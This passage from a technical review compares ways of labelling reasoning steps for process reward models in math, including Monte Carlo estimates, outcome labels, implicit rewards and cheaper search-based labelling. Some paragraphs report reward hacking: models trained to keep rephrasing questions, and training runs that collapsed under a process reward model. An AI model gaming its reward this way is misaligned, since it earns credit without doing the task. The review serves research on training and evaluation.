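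Soft labels avoid the choice of threshold, but they have not done better than hard labels. Zhang and colleagues found little difference between the two on the full 3 million solutions, as the *Math-Shepherd* team had on their smaller set. Hard labels did much better on both tests only after a consensus filter cut the data to 1.5 million solutions. The filter keeps solutions where a model judge agrees with the Monte Carlo labels about the first error.

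Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise had previously hidden the difference between hard and soft labels, and that soft labels make correct and incorrect steps harder to distinguish by giving many fully correct steps a value below 1. The filter probably widens the gap. It removes solutions whose hard labels contradict the judge, so the remaining hard labels are mostly right. A correct step from which three of eight rollouts succeeded also survives the filter, but its soft label is still 0.375. In the visual data, hard labels beat soft labels by more than three points without such a filter, so their advantage does not always depend on filtering.

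### Completions that correct themselves

Counting successes discards information in the completions. A completion that includes "wait, 481 is 13 × 37" is evidence against the earlier step, even though it ends on the right answer. Xie and colleagues use this evidence by having a 7-billion-parameter model judge check, for every successful completion, whether a later step explicitly corrects the step being labelled. If so, they count the completion as a failure for that step, then compute the hard label as usual.

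On the PRM800K steps, this raised label accuracy for all seven completers, by 1 to 7 points. A 14-billion-parameter judge raised it by up to 10 points. The correction can only turn positive labels into negative ones, so the gains confirm that self-correcting completions had been inflating the labels. The best accuracy was still 71%, so a good deal of error must have other causes, such as completers failing to finish solutions from sound steps or the judge missing recoveries.

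The second part of their method, *noise-aware training*, aims at what is left:

1. Train a process model on the corrected hard labels.
2. Have it score every step in its own training data.
3. Where the score differs from the label by more than a set threshold, replace the label with the score.
4. Retrain, and repeat with a smaller threshold (0.3, then 0.2, then 0.1).

The idea is that a model trained on many steps will have learned what a sound step looks like, and can overrule a label that resulted from bad luck. The danger is that it also overrules correct labels it has not understood, or confirms mistakes it has already absorbed. In this experiment the benefit was larger. All three models below learned from the same 128,000 solutions with eight completions per step:

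| Training labels | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hard labels | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| After removing self-corrected successes | 44.3 | 74.7% |
| After noise-aware training as well | 57.4 | 75.9% |

F1 nearly doubled without any extra completions, although the judge had to read the successful ones, which also takes compute. The best-of-8 result is less impressive, because majority voting over the same candidates scored 75.8%. Xie and colleagues tested only reward models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and did not try them in reinforcement learning.

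### When the chance of success is the right target

Much of this criticism matters less when the labels are used to guide search. A search program should extend the partial solution most likely to end in the right answer, and Monte Carlo labels estimate that likelihood directly. This choice doesn't require a judgment of whether the last step was correct.

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rewarding Progress* that a step's score should include its *progress*, the change in the chance of success from before the step to after it. Otherwise, a step that lowers the chance from 0.55 to 0.50 outranks one that raises it from 0.25 to 0.45, and a search guided by these scores drops the line of reasoning that was improving. In their tests with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, beam search guided by both the chance of success and progress was eight times as compute-efficient as beam search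 guided by the chance of success alone.

A completer that is so weak it always fails, or so strong it always succeeds, can't show whether a step made progress. Setlur and colleagues varied the completer's strength by letting it make $k$ attempts and keep a correct one if there was any. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, this raises the success rate to $1-(1-p)^k$. A hard label based on $k$ samples has the same probability of being positive, so taking more samples for a hard label has the same effect as using a stronger completer. For a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, four attempts worked better than two or 32.

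*Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) offers the best evidence that plain value can be enough. The researchers cut long reasoning traces at random points, sampled one completion from each cut, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to predict whether the result would be correct. The completions came from the same small DeepSeek model whose search they then guided. With 256 generations per problem, the search averaged 45.7% on four sets of competition problems. The same search scored 41.6% with the *Math-Shepherd* reward model and 40.2% with a 7-billion-parameter one from Zhang and colleagues, while majority voting scored 39.7%. Training data explains part of the margin, since the other two reward models were trained on much shorter solutions. With a 14-billion-parameter generator, the lead over majority voting shrank from 6 points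 to 1.4, perhaps because the small completer's chances of success were a poorer guide to the larger model's, though that run also used only 64 generations.

A model trained to judge correctness may not be much use for guiding tree search. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) tested several kinds of tree search on 23 sets of problems, using the same 7-billion-parameter reward model from Zhang and colleagues, which was trained on consensus-filtered hard labels. None beat best-of-8, which reached 72.7%, and all generated many more tokens. The correlation between a step's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Some decline is unavoidable, since even a perfect estimate is less predictive of the outcome when more of the solution remains to be written.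 But tree search has to choose between steps early, when the scores are least informative.

Sampling error also does more damage in search than in an average. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) analyses how choosing the highest of many noisy scores can lead to a dead end even when a workable continuation is available. If eight continuations all have $p = 0.3$ and each is scored with eight completions, the highest estimate will be roughly 0.54 on average.

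So value is a reasonable target when only the final answer matters and the completer resembles the model doing the search, or at least succeeds more often after that model's good steps than after its bad ones. It is a poor target for finding mistakes. In reinforcement learning, it can also reward steps that achieve nothing. Setlur and colleagues found that value scores from strong completers trained models to keep rephrasing the question, because a strong completer succeeds just as well after a rephrasing.

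### What a larger sampling budget buys

With soft labels, going from 8 to 32 completions per step halves the standard error but takes about 66,000 more tokens per solution, on the averages used earlier. Those tokens could label almost three more solutions at eight completions per step. Setlur and colleagues tested this trade-off and found that more solutions worked better on a small budget and more completions per step on a large one. Much of the sampling error also averages out in training, because the model trains on many similar steps whose labels err in different directions. This is presumably why a single completion per cut was enough for value-guided search.

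Completer bias doesn't even out in this way. If a completer reliably repairs a certain kind of error, every such error in the training set gets a label that is too high, and the reward model learns to accept it. A stronger completer reaches the right answer from more sound steps, but also from more wrong ones. Reducing the bias takes information that a count of right answers doesn't contain, which has to come from reading the steps or the completions.

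## What step labels add to outcome labels

Biased step labels can still be worth their compute if they train a better reward model than outcome labels do. Early experiments suggested that they do, at least on hard problems. In later experiments, whether they did depended on what the reward model was used for.

### The first comparisons

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues found that outcome and step labels led to similar final accuracy on grade-school problems. Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison on MATH with much stronger models and human step labels. Their process model solved 78.2% of 500 test problems when choosing among up to 1,860 solutions per problem, while their outcome model did only slightly better than majority voting. On 234 questions from recent school science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the process model scored 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8% and majority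 voting 61.3%.

However, the two models had been trained on different solutions. The outcome model's training set was about ten times larger and sampled at random, while the process model's consisted largely of convincing wrong solutions. So the team ran a controlled comparison with smaller reward models, using their best process model in place of human labellers. The small models were all trained on the same solutions, but some used the large model's step labels, some used its label for the whole solution, and some used a check of the final answer. The models trained on step labels performed best at every dataset size, from one to 200 solutions per problem.

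The large model's judgments of whole solutions also beat the final-answer check, which suggests that step labels help both by not rewarding solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning and by showing where the first mistake is. Monte Carlo labels probably do less to avoid rewarding bad reasoning, because they also depend on final answers.

The *Math-Shepherd* team made the corresponding comparison for Monte Carlo labels. These are their best-of-256 results on MATH500, in percent:

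| Generator | Majority voting | Outcome model | Process model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | 39.4 | 40.4 | 44.5 |
| LLemma-34B | 44.2 | 43.7 | 46.0 |
| DeepSeek-67B | 45.4 | 45.3 | 47.0 |

The process model scores higher each time, but its lead shrinks, and the last gap of 1.7 points is eight or nine problems out of 500. On grade-school problems, the gaps are between 0.7 and 1.4 points.

Both reward models trained on the same solutions, about 270,000 for MATH, so the experiment matched the number of solutions but used very unequal amounts of compute. The team also found that the process model is more data-efficient, with a lead of about 4 points when each model trains on 10,000 solutions, but that comparison has the same imbalance. At the ratio of roughly 36 to 1 worked out above, the compute used for those 10,000 solutions with Monte Carlo labels could have produced about 360,000 with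 outcome labels, which is more than the whole MATH training set.

### One pair of models, two tests

By 2025 the process model's advantage in best-of-N had nearly disappeared in at least one strong pair of models. Zhang and colleagues compared two 72-billion-parameter Qwen reward models, an outcome model and a process model. On best-of-8, the outcome model averaged 68.9% over seven problem sets and the process model 69.3%, though the outcome model was ahead on four of the seven. The gap was much larger on ProcessBench, where the outcome model had an F1 of 38.9 and the process model 78.3.

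In best-of-8, a reward model has to pick a finished solution with the right answer, and outcome labels record which solutions have one. Best-of-8 also leaves little room for a better reward model to score higher, because majority voting already scored 66.2% and a perfect choice would have scored 74.7%.

ProcessBench tests whether a model can locate the first mistake in a solution, which an outcome label doesn't mark. To apply it to the outcome model, Zhang and colleagues cut each solution off after every step and had the model score each partial solution. The model located the first mistake in only 19% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions, compared with 65% for the process model. If the outcome model was trained only on finished solutions, some of that gap may come from the unfamiliar input. An outcome model trained to make a prediction after every token, like the verifier of Cobbe and colleagues,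 might do better.

ProcessBench and best-of-N also reward opposite behavior on solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. ProcessBench contains 521 of these, half of them from Omni-MATH, and the 72-billion-parameter process model located the error in 58% of them on average. Best-of-N gives no credit for locating these errors, and a model that rejects such a solution may even score lower, because the checker would have accepted its answer.

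The doubling of F1 on ProcessBench seems to come mostly from a model judge rather than from the Monte Carlo labels. The process model's training data had passed a consensus filter, in which the judge confirmed the position of every error. Zhang and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 860,000 solutions with unfiltered Monte Carlo labels. It scored 40.1, hardly more than the outcome model, though it was a tenth of that model's size. Their released 7-billion-parameter model, trained on the filtered labels, scored 73.5.

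Zhang and colleagues also found signs that some process models behave like outcome models. The *Math-Shepherd* model and three others each gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. If researchers rank solutions by their lowest step score, as *Math-Shepherd* did, the score for the answer often determines the ranking.

### Step scores inside an outcome model

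If a process model can end up judging outcomes, an outcome model might also contain usable step scores. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, show how to build one that does. They use a language model as the reward model and keep a frozen copy of it from before training, the reference model. Let $\pi(y)$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ be the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give to a solution $y$. The reward is

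$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where $\beta$ is a constant, set to 0.05 in their experiments. Training needs only outcome labels. One option is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, with $r(y)$ squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. This makes the trained model more likely than the reference to write correct solutions and less likely to write incorrect ones.

Step scores follow because a language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the tokens. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, which can stop anywhere. Let $s_i$ be the solution up to the end of step $i$, and define

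$$q_i = \beta \log \frac{\pi(s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_i)}$$

The reward for step $i$ is $q_i - q_{i-1}$. If training has made the model five times less likely than the reference model to write "42 ÷ 3 = 16" as step 3 of the pen problem, that step's reward is 0.05 × log(1/5), or about −0.08. A step that both models are equally likely to write gets a reward of 0.

So far this is only a way to split a sum. The reason $q_i$ deserves to be called a value is its relation to the completions that might follow. Let $c$ be a completion written by the reference model from $s_i$. The average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over all such completions is

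$$\sum_c \pi_{\text{ref}}(c \mid s_i)\, \frac{\pi(s_i)\,\pi(c \mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_i)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(c \mid s_i)} = \frac{\pi(s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_i)} \sum_c \pi(c \mid s_i) = \frac{\pi(s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_i)}$$

The reference model's probabilities for $c$ cancel, and the trained model's sum to 1. Taking logarithms and multiplying by $\beta$ gives

$$q_i = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_c\left[e^{r(s_i c)/\beta}\right]$$

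So $q_i$ is a kind of average of the final reward over every completion the reference model could write, and it can be computed without sampling any of them. For a given reward, $q_i$ approaches the plain average, which corresponds to a soft label, as $\beta$ becomes very large, and the maximum, which corresponds to a hard label, as $\beta$ becomes very small. Yuan and colleagues argue that an intermediate $\beta$ should avoid the worst errors of both.

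That last argument is weaker than the derivation. The identity holds for any two language models, trained or not, and $q_i$ averages the reward the model has learned, which may differ from true correctness. If the model has learned to reward something superficial, $q_i$ is an average of that, so only experiments can show whether the step scores are good.

Yuan and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter Llama models on eight solutions to each of 33,000 problems and tested them with best-of-64 on MATH500, using three generators. Their implicit models beat their own reimplementation of *Math-Shepherd*, whose data collection took 38.8 times as many operations as training an outcome model. The paper's abstract presents this factor as a saving in training data. Adding Monte Carlo step labels to the implicit model's training brought no further improvement. Training on more solutions per problem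 improved results more than training on more problems. The implicit models need extra compute at test time because both the trained model and a reference model have to read each solution, but dropping the reference model reduced accuracy little or not at all when the starting model had already been trained on preferences.

This experiment also comes closest to a comparison at equal compute. Yuan and colleagues trained each kind of model on several amounts of data and plotted best-of-64 accuracy against the operations needed to collect the data and train the model. At the same budget, the implicit models were the most accurate. The plot supports outcome labels over Monte Carlo labels for this task, but the two kinds of model also compute their scores differently, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. The evidence still lacks a test of an ordinary outcome model that is trained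 on 36 times as many solutions as the Monte Carlo model and evaluated on finding errors in ProcessBench as well as picking answers.

Implicit models do badly at finding errors, judging by the two Zhang and colleagues tested. EurusPRM-Stage1 and EurusPRM-Stage2, with 7 billion parameters each, scored 31.2 and 31.3 on ProcessBench, slightly above the 28.9 of a Qwen model trained on the *Math-Shepherd* labels. But the two approaches fail in opposite ways. On Omni-MATH, the model trained on *Math-Shepherd* labels accepted 95% of correct solutions and found 4% of the errors, while EurusPRM-Stage2 accepted only 19% and found 23%. Implicit models may do badly because a log-ratio measures how one model differs from another and has no natural cut-off between right and wrong.

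In best-of-8, EurusPRM-Stage2 scored 62.0%, four points below majority voting. But when Gadetsky and colleagues tested the implicit models of Yuan and colleagues on three problem sets, they got averages of 60.0% and 60.1%, about the same as most of the process models they compared. The two evaluations used different implicit models and combined the step scores differently, so it is hard to tell how much of the poor result is due to the method.

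EurusPRM comes from the same line of work as PRIME (*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*; Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which uses the implicit reward in reinforcement learning. Because the reward model needs only outcome labels, it can keep learning from the solutions that the language model writes during the run, without sampling extra completions.

### Copied labels and no labels

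A cruder method is to copy the outcome label onto every step. Xu and colleagues did this too, but it mislabels the correct opening steps of a failed solution. *FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lets the reward model discount these labels. For each step, the model divides its probability among "right", "wrong" and a buffer. If the step is labelled 1, the loss only pushes the combined probability of "right" and the buffer toward 1. If the step is labelled 0, it does the same for "wrong" and the buffer. When a label conflicts with the model's own prediction, the model can therefore move probability into the buffer instead of learning the label.

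To prevent everything from being put in the buffer every time, Sun and colleagues count the buffer only some of the time during training, at random. They also remove the buffer on the last step, where the outcome label is most reliable, and give that step extra weight.

Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the *Math-Shepherd* solutions with the step labels removed. It scored 53.0 on ProcessBench, against 28.9 for the model trained on the dataset's Monte Carlo labels. Training on a fifth of the data gave 49.1, two-fifths gave 41.7 and four-fifths gave 46.4, which suggests that scores vary a good deal between training runs. The 49.1 run used both the random buffer and the extra weight on the last step. With a fifth of the data and neither of these, the score was 28.5, and with the random buffer alone it was 34.3. They compared last-step weights on ProcessBench itself,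 so the best setting may score somewhat lower on new problems.

Gadetsky and colleagues also do without outcome labels. Their unsupervised process reward model relies on what a language model has already learned about mathematics. To score a proposed first error, they insert a plus sign after each step before it and a minus sign after the error, then add up the log-probabilities that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct assigns to these signs. A high total means that position for the error is plausible under the model.

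To get better judgments, they put several marked solutions into one prompt, so that each serves as an example for those that follow. The model then tends to favour the same error position for every solution, so they correct for this. They then train a copy of the model to propose error positions that get a high joint score. The finished reward model reads one solution at a time, like other reward models.

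The unsupervised model was trained on the solutions in PRM800K without their labels. Training took about 5.5 hours on eight H200 processors, compared with 4.25 hours for an otherwise identical model that used the human labels. The unsupervised model scored 58.3 on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, 52.6 on MATH, 42.7 on OlympiadBench and 39.8 on Omni-MATH. The same Qwen model, scoring each solution separately and without the extra training, scored 8 to 13 points lower on every part. In best-of-8, the unsupervised model scored 60.1% and the model trained on human labels scored 60.0%.

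| Reward model | Parameters | Labels used in training | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen on *Math-Shepherd* data | 7 billion | Monte Carlo | 28.9 |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | 7 billion | outcome* | 31.3 |
| Qwen outcome model | 72 billion | outcome | 38.9 |
| Qwen on 860,000 solutions | 7 billion | Monte Carlo | 40.1 |
| Unsupervised model | 14 billion | none | 48.4 |
| FreePRM | 7 billion | outcome | 53.0 |
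| Qwen on PRM800K | 7 billion | human | 56.5 |
| Qwen process model | 72 billion | Monte Carlo, filtered by a judge | 78.3 |

*Zhang and colleagues describe EurusPRM as relying on outcome labels, but Sun and colleagues list it among the models with step labels.

The models differ in size, starting point and training problems, so small differences in the table mean little. Even so, the table provides little support for using unfiltered Monte Carlo labels to teach error-finding. Researchers have proposed many other alternatives to Monte Carlo step labels. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) includes one that transfers what an outcome model has learned to a process model, and another, SPARE, that labels steps automatically using a reference solution.

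### Search and reinforcement learning

The case for Monte Carlo labels is stronger when only the final answer matters. Setlur and colleagues make the strongest claims for them. They train reward models, called *process advantage verifiers*, to predict a step's progress as measured with a separate completer. In search, they add a fraction of this progress to the model's own estimated chance of success.

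They compared beam search guided by these scores with best-of-N under an outcome model, using Gemma models trained on MATH. Beam search was 8 to 10 points more accurate. To match the outcome model's best-of-128 accuracy, it needed a fifth of the compute with the 2-billion-parameter model, half with the 9-billion one and two-thirds with the 27-billion one. (Elsewhere, the paper says it used 5 to 10 times less compute.) Some of the gain comes from the search method, since the 9-billion-parameter model's verifier beat the outcome model by about 4 points when it only ranked finished solutions.

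These ratios include the compute for search but not for labelling, which is done only once. By the averages used earlier, generating the completions for 100,000 training solutions takes roughly as much compute as writing 3.5 million solutions. A fivefold saving over best-of-128 avoids about 102 solutions per problem, so the compute saved in search would match the compute used for labelling after about 34,000 problems. With a 1.5-fold saving, this would take about 82,000 problems. A widely used service would reach these totals quickly, but a research group running a few benchmarks would not.

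In reinforcement learning, the first gains from step rewards were small. In *Math-Shepherd*, two 7-billion-parameter models scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on MATH with step rewards than with outcome rewards, and about 2.3 points higher on grade-school problems. Setlur and colleagues report larger gains from adding a progress reward to the outcome reward. Test accuracy rose by more than 7 points over the outcome reward alone, and the 2-billion-parameter model matched the outcome reward's accuracy with a sixth of the training samples. This is probably because an outcome reward penalises every step of a failed attempt equally, while a progress reward can still encourage the good steps.

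The same paper also shows when step rewards add nothing. Let $V$ be the model's chance of success before a step and $Q$ its chance afterwards, so that its own progress is $Q - V$. If progress has weight $\alpha$, the combined reward is

$$Q + \alpha(Q - V) = (1+\alpha)Q - \alpha V$$

$V$ is the same whichever step the model writes next, so on average it doesn't affect which steps training encourages. That leaves the outcome-based signal $Q$, multiplied by a constant. Step rewards estimated from the model's own completions can therefore make training less noisy, but they don't change its average direction. New information about which steps to prefer has to come from a different completer.

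In *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) find that outcome-based training already contains step rewards. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method, samples a group of solutions to a problem. It gives every token in a solution the same *advantage*, which is the solution's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

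Suppose a group has six solutions to the pen problem, three of them correct. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so correct solutions have an advantage of +1 and incorrect ones −1. If three solutions open with the same line, "5 × 12 = 60", and only one of them is correct, the line gets a total of +1 − 1 − 1 = −1. A soft label from the same three solutions would be 1/3, which corresponds to an advantage of (1/3 − 1/2) ÷ 1/2 = −1/3 for each copy of the line, also −1 in total. GRPO has in effect given the shared line a Monte Carlo label with three completions.

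Sullivan and Koller prove that this equality always holds if the loss averages over tokens and the model makes one update per batch. How much it matters depends on how much text the solutions share. In training runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, all but 12 of 6,700 groups of six solutions had some overlap, though a few shared opening words are enough to count. The shared portion grew as training went on. Once a solution diverges from all the others, its remaining tokens get only the outcome reward.

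The pen example also shows a flaw in these hidden labels. The first line is correct, yet training makes it less likely, and the penalty is applied three times because three solutions contain the line. Sullivan and Koller correct for this by dividing each token's contribution by the number of solutions that share it, which needs no step labels and almost no extra compute. On five sets of problems, with two small models and two settings each, the modified method beat ordinary GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons. It also reached a higher validation accuracy in fewer than half as many training steps. Several of the test sets are small, so individual comparisons are uncertain.

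Process reward models are also vulnerable to reward hacking, which the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO, gave as one reason for not using one. Gadetsky and colleagues saw reward hacking when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using only the reward model trained on human labels, and training collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations. With the unsupervised reward model, the same run finished normally, although a run with the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B eventually collapsed under either reward. They have not fully explained the difference. The unsupervised rewards produced better average accuracy than checking final answers for all three models they trained, by 0.9 to 4.1 points, if the last checkpoint before the collapse is used for Qwen2.5-7B.

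## Cheaper estimates for each solution

Sampling eight completions from every step is a wasteful way to get Monte Carlo labels, even when the labels are worth having. The token count is roughly $TRK/2$, so researchers can reduce it by testing fewer of the $K$ steps, sampling fewer than $T$ completions from each, or replacing completions with something much shorter. None of these changes removes completer bias by itself, though some methods add a correction for it.

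### Fewer steps tested

If only the first error matters, most tests are unnecessary. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, Luo, Liu and colleagues of Google DeepMind find the error with a binary search, the core of a method they call OmegaPRM. Take a 16-step solution that ends in a wrong answer and goes wrong at step 11:

1. Sample eight completions from step 8. At least one succeeds, so steps 1 to 8 count as correct.
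2. Sample eight from step 12. All fail, so the error is in steps 9 to 12.
3. Sample eight from step 10. At least one succeeds, which leaves steps 11 and 12.
4. Sample eight from step 11. All fail, so step 11 is the first error.

Four tests replace 15 (the last step never needs one). The completions add up to 184 steps of text, compared with 960 if every step is tested. Royer, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Monte Carlo Net Information Gain*, work out the average for an error that is equally likely to be at any step. In the notation used here it is

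$$\frac{TR}{2}\log_2 K$$

tokens, so the binary search needs a fraction $\log_2 K/(K-1)$ of the full cost. That is 40% for the nine-step solutions priced earlier, 27% for 16 steps and 7% for 100.

Binary search saves less when compared with testing the steps in order and stopping at the first failure. For ten-step solutions, the same assumptions predict that binary search needs half as many tokens as this sequential search. In *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, Sun, Du and colleagues (2025) measured 55% on 800 incorrect solutions averaging about ten steps.

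The search relies on the strong assumption that completions can succeed from any step before the first error and from none after it. Luo and colleagues state this as "no false positives or negatives". Suppose the error is at step 5, but one of the eight completions from step 8 corrects it. The search then moves to steps 9 to 16 and never tests the earlier steps again, so steps 5 to 8 all count as correct. If every step had its own test, one such completion would make only one label wrong.

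The opposite mistake becomes rarer, because the search tests fewer sound steps and has fewer chances to fail on one. Take the chances of success from the invented dataset above, 0.3 from a sound step and 0.05 after an error, with eight completions per test. For the 16-step solution with its first error at step 11, the results would be:

| Method | Error placed correctly | Too early | Too late |
|---|---|---|---|
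| Binary search | 39% | 9% | 52% |
| Testing in order until a step fails | 37% | 45% | 19% |

So the binary search is about as accurate here, but it makes the labels more lenient. In practice the chance of success usually rises as a correct solution progresses, which would help both methods.

OmegaPRM also reuses its completions. Every failed completion is an incorrect solution whose opening steps already have labels, so the program can search it for a new first error. It gives priority to completions that fail from a promising position, since these are thought to contain the most instructive mistakes, and runs up to 100 searches per problem. With the same compute, Luo and colleagues got 15 million labelled examples this way and 200,000 by testing every step, a 75-fold gain. Binary search on 16 pieces explains a factor of about four, so most of the rest presumably comes from reuse. A model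 also learns less from examples that share a problem and its opening steps than from the same number of unrelated ones, and the team trained on only a tenth of the 15 million.

They tested the reward model with a weighted vote over 64 solutions, choosing the answer whose solutions had the highest total reward score. On MATH500, Gemini Pro reached 69.4%, compared with 67.2% when the reward model had learned from labels made by testing every step. The new labels therefore take less compute and are apparently no worse. Plain majority voting also scored 67.2%, so the gain over using no reward model is about two points. The paper's abstract reports a rise from 51% because it compares the weighted vote with the accuracy of a single solution.

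Unlike the teams discussed earlier, Luo and colleagues found soft labels better than hard ones, with 70.1% accuracy against 63.3% on a small set of labelled steps. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) describes another adaptive search and also uses soft labels. Its training problems come from GSM8K and MATH500. Most researchers reserve MATH500 for testing, and a high score on it would mean little for a model trained on its problems.

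*SAPO* (2026) describes a way to skip the search. A reward model scores the steps, the program picks the most likely first error, and the completer samples only around that step. The reward model then trains for another round on the corrected labels. This should take very little compute, but the method may never test an error that the reward model scores highly.

### Fewer completions per step

An easy problem needs fewer completions than a hard one. EpicPRM, the method of Sun, Du and colleagues, first samples completions from the bare problem, starting with 16 and adding more until at least ten are correct. That number then applies to each step it tests. The method also starts its binary search earlier in hard problems and later in easy ones, because the team had looked at 22,000 incorrect solutions and found that the first error tends to come early when the problem is hard. They compared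 three ways of labelling the same 800 solutions:

| Search | Steps tested | Completions | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| In order, 48 completions per step | 4,204 | 210,000 | 76.7 million |
| Binary, 48 completions per step | 2,620 | 134,000 | 42.5 million |
| EpicPRM | 2,539 | 70,000 | 27.3 million |

The adjusted starting point saves few tests, so nearly all of EpicPRM's further saving comes from sampling less. In total, it uses 36% of the tokens of the sequential search. But that comparison assumes the sequential search samples 48 completions per step, six times the usual number. With eight, the sequential search would give rougher estimates but need only about 13 million tokens, less than half of what EpicPRM uses.

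The precision allows a better labelling rule. EpicPRM divides the estimated chance of success after a step by the estimated chance when starting from the problem alone, and labels the step 1 if the ratio is above 0.5. If the completer solves a problem 60% of the time from scratch and 20% of the time after some step, the ratio is a third and the step is labelled 0, although its hard label would be 1. This partly solves the problem of finding one threshold that suits both easy and hard problems. To estimate these chances, EpicPRM weights each completion by the logarithm of its perplexity, a measure of how surprising the text is to the model. The formula as printed gives the most weight to the least likely completions, which is a little odd.

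A 1.5-billion-parameter reward model trained on 50,000 of these step labels scored 35.5 on ProcessBench. The same model scored 26.6 when trained on the *Math-Shepherd* labels and 41.1 when trained on the human labels in PRM800K. When the reward models chose the best of 128 solutions from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on MATH500, accuracy was 61.8% with these labels, 55.8% with the *Math-Shepherd* labels and 62.2% with PRM800K. Labelling took four A100 processors about 260 hours.

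SCAN, the method of Ding and colleagues, reduces compute by sampling completions for only some solutions. A 1.5-billion-parameter model writes 64 or 128 solutions to each problem, and its *self-confidence* on that problem is the share that are correct. Solutions that reach the right answer on high-confidence problems enter the training set without completions, with every step labelled correct. Only incorrect solutions to these problems get completions, eight per step, and sampling stops at the first step from which all eight fail.

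The team then softens the labels just before that point, because a strong completer tends to place the error slightly too late. For the last two steps before the first failure, the label becomes

$$\min\left(\frac{y_i^{\text{soft}}}{\text{self-confidence}},\ 1\right)$$

and earlier steps keep their hard labels. If the model solves a problem 80% of the time and two of eight completions succeed, the label is 0.25/0.8, or about 0.31. Like EpicPRM's ratio, this compares the step with the completer's ability on the whole problem. When Ding and colleagues tried the procedure on ProcessBench solutions, SCAN lowered the share of noisy samples from 52% to 29% with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen completer and from 56% to 19% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama one.

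They put the inference compute at 6% of that for ordinary Monte Carlo labelling. Each run generated 64 or 128 solutions to each of 7,500 problems and kept between 15,000 and 40,000, so it generated 24 to 32 solutions for each one kept. In tokens, this is close to the 35 solution lengths of completions that the ordinary method needs. The 6% therefore probably either depends heavily on the small completer, which takes about a fifth of the operations of a 7-billion-parameter one, or excludes the discarded solutions. The measured total is still low, at 174 GPU-hours for 101,000 solutions, or about six GPU-seconds each.

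The 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on these solutions scored 56.8 on ProcessBench, against 28.9 for the same base model with *Math-Shepherd* data and 56.5 with PRM800K. Adding 97,000 solutions labelled by two larger completers raised this to 59.1. In best-of-8 the two SCAN models scored 69.1% and 70.1%, compared with 68.7% for majority voting. However, the labels miss any error in a solution that reaches the right answer, because every such solution is accepted as correct. The reward models also seem better at detecting calculation errors than logical ones. In a hand check of 60 errors, one model detected 15 of 20 calculation errors and 9 of 20 logical ones.

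Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction*, leave the sampling as it is and get more out of it. Their method, ComMCS, uses the fact that the chance of success after step $i$ equals the average chance after step $i+1$, taken over all the next steps the model might write. The completions already sampled from the next step therefore say something about the current one. With $\hat p_i$ as the soft label of step $i$, the new estimate is

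$$\tilde p_i = c\,\hat p_i + (1-c)\,\hat p_{i+1}$$

and its variance is

$$c^2\,\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{T} + (1-c)^2\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}[p_{i+1}(1-p_{i+1})]}{T} + \text{Var}(p_{i+1})\right)$$

The last term appears because different next steps lead to different chances of success. If $p_i = 0.5$ and the chance after the next step varies with a standard deviation of 0.3, the best weight is $c \approx 0.78$, and eight completions give the precision of about ten, so the method needs about 20% fewer completions for the same precision. Sun, Li and colleagues get a similar result in a simulation. In training they do not know these variances, so they estimate them with the reward model and use $c = 1$ if no weight seems to help.

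The new estimate is unbiased only if the next step is a random draw from the completer. This condition fails if a different model wrote the solution, or if the researchers selected solutions for being wrong. The estimate also makes errors harder to locate, because a wrong step lowers the label of the step before it. For example, a sound step's label falls from 0.6 to 0.47 if the next step is wrong and has a label of 0.

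The benefit depended on the model. In best-of-32 on MATH500, a reward model based on DeepSeekMath 7B improved from 23.6% to 25.8%, while one based on Qwen2.5-Math 7B stayed at 29.0%. The DeepSeek model also reached 25.8% with a fixed weight of 0.9, so the estimated weights may not be worth their complexity.

### No completions at all

A program can append the right answer to a partial solution and measure the probability the model assigns to that answer, rather than sampling completions. The model then processes a few tokens instead of generating the rest of the solution.

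The obvious label is the rise in the right answer's probability, but a step can make several answers more likely at once. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, therefore subtract the rise for wrong answers. Let $q$ be the problem, $z_i$ the step, $a^*$ the right answer and $\tilde a_1, \dots, \tilde a_M$ wrong ones. The step's score is

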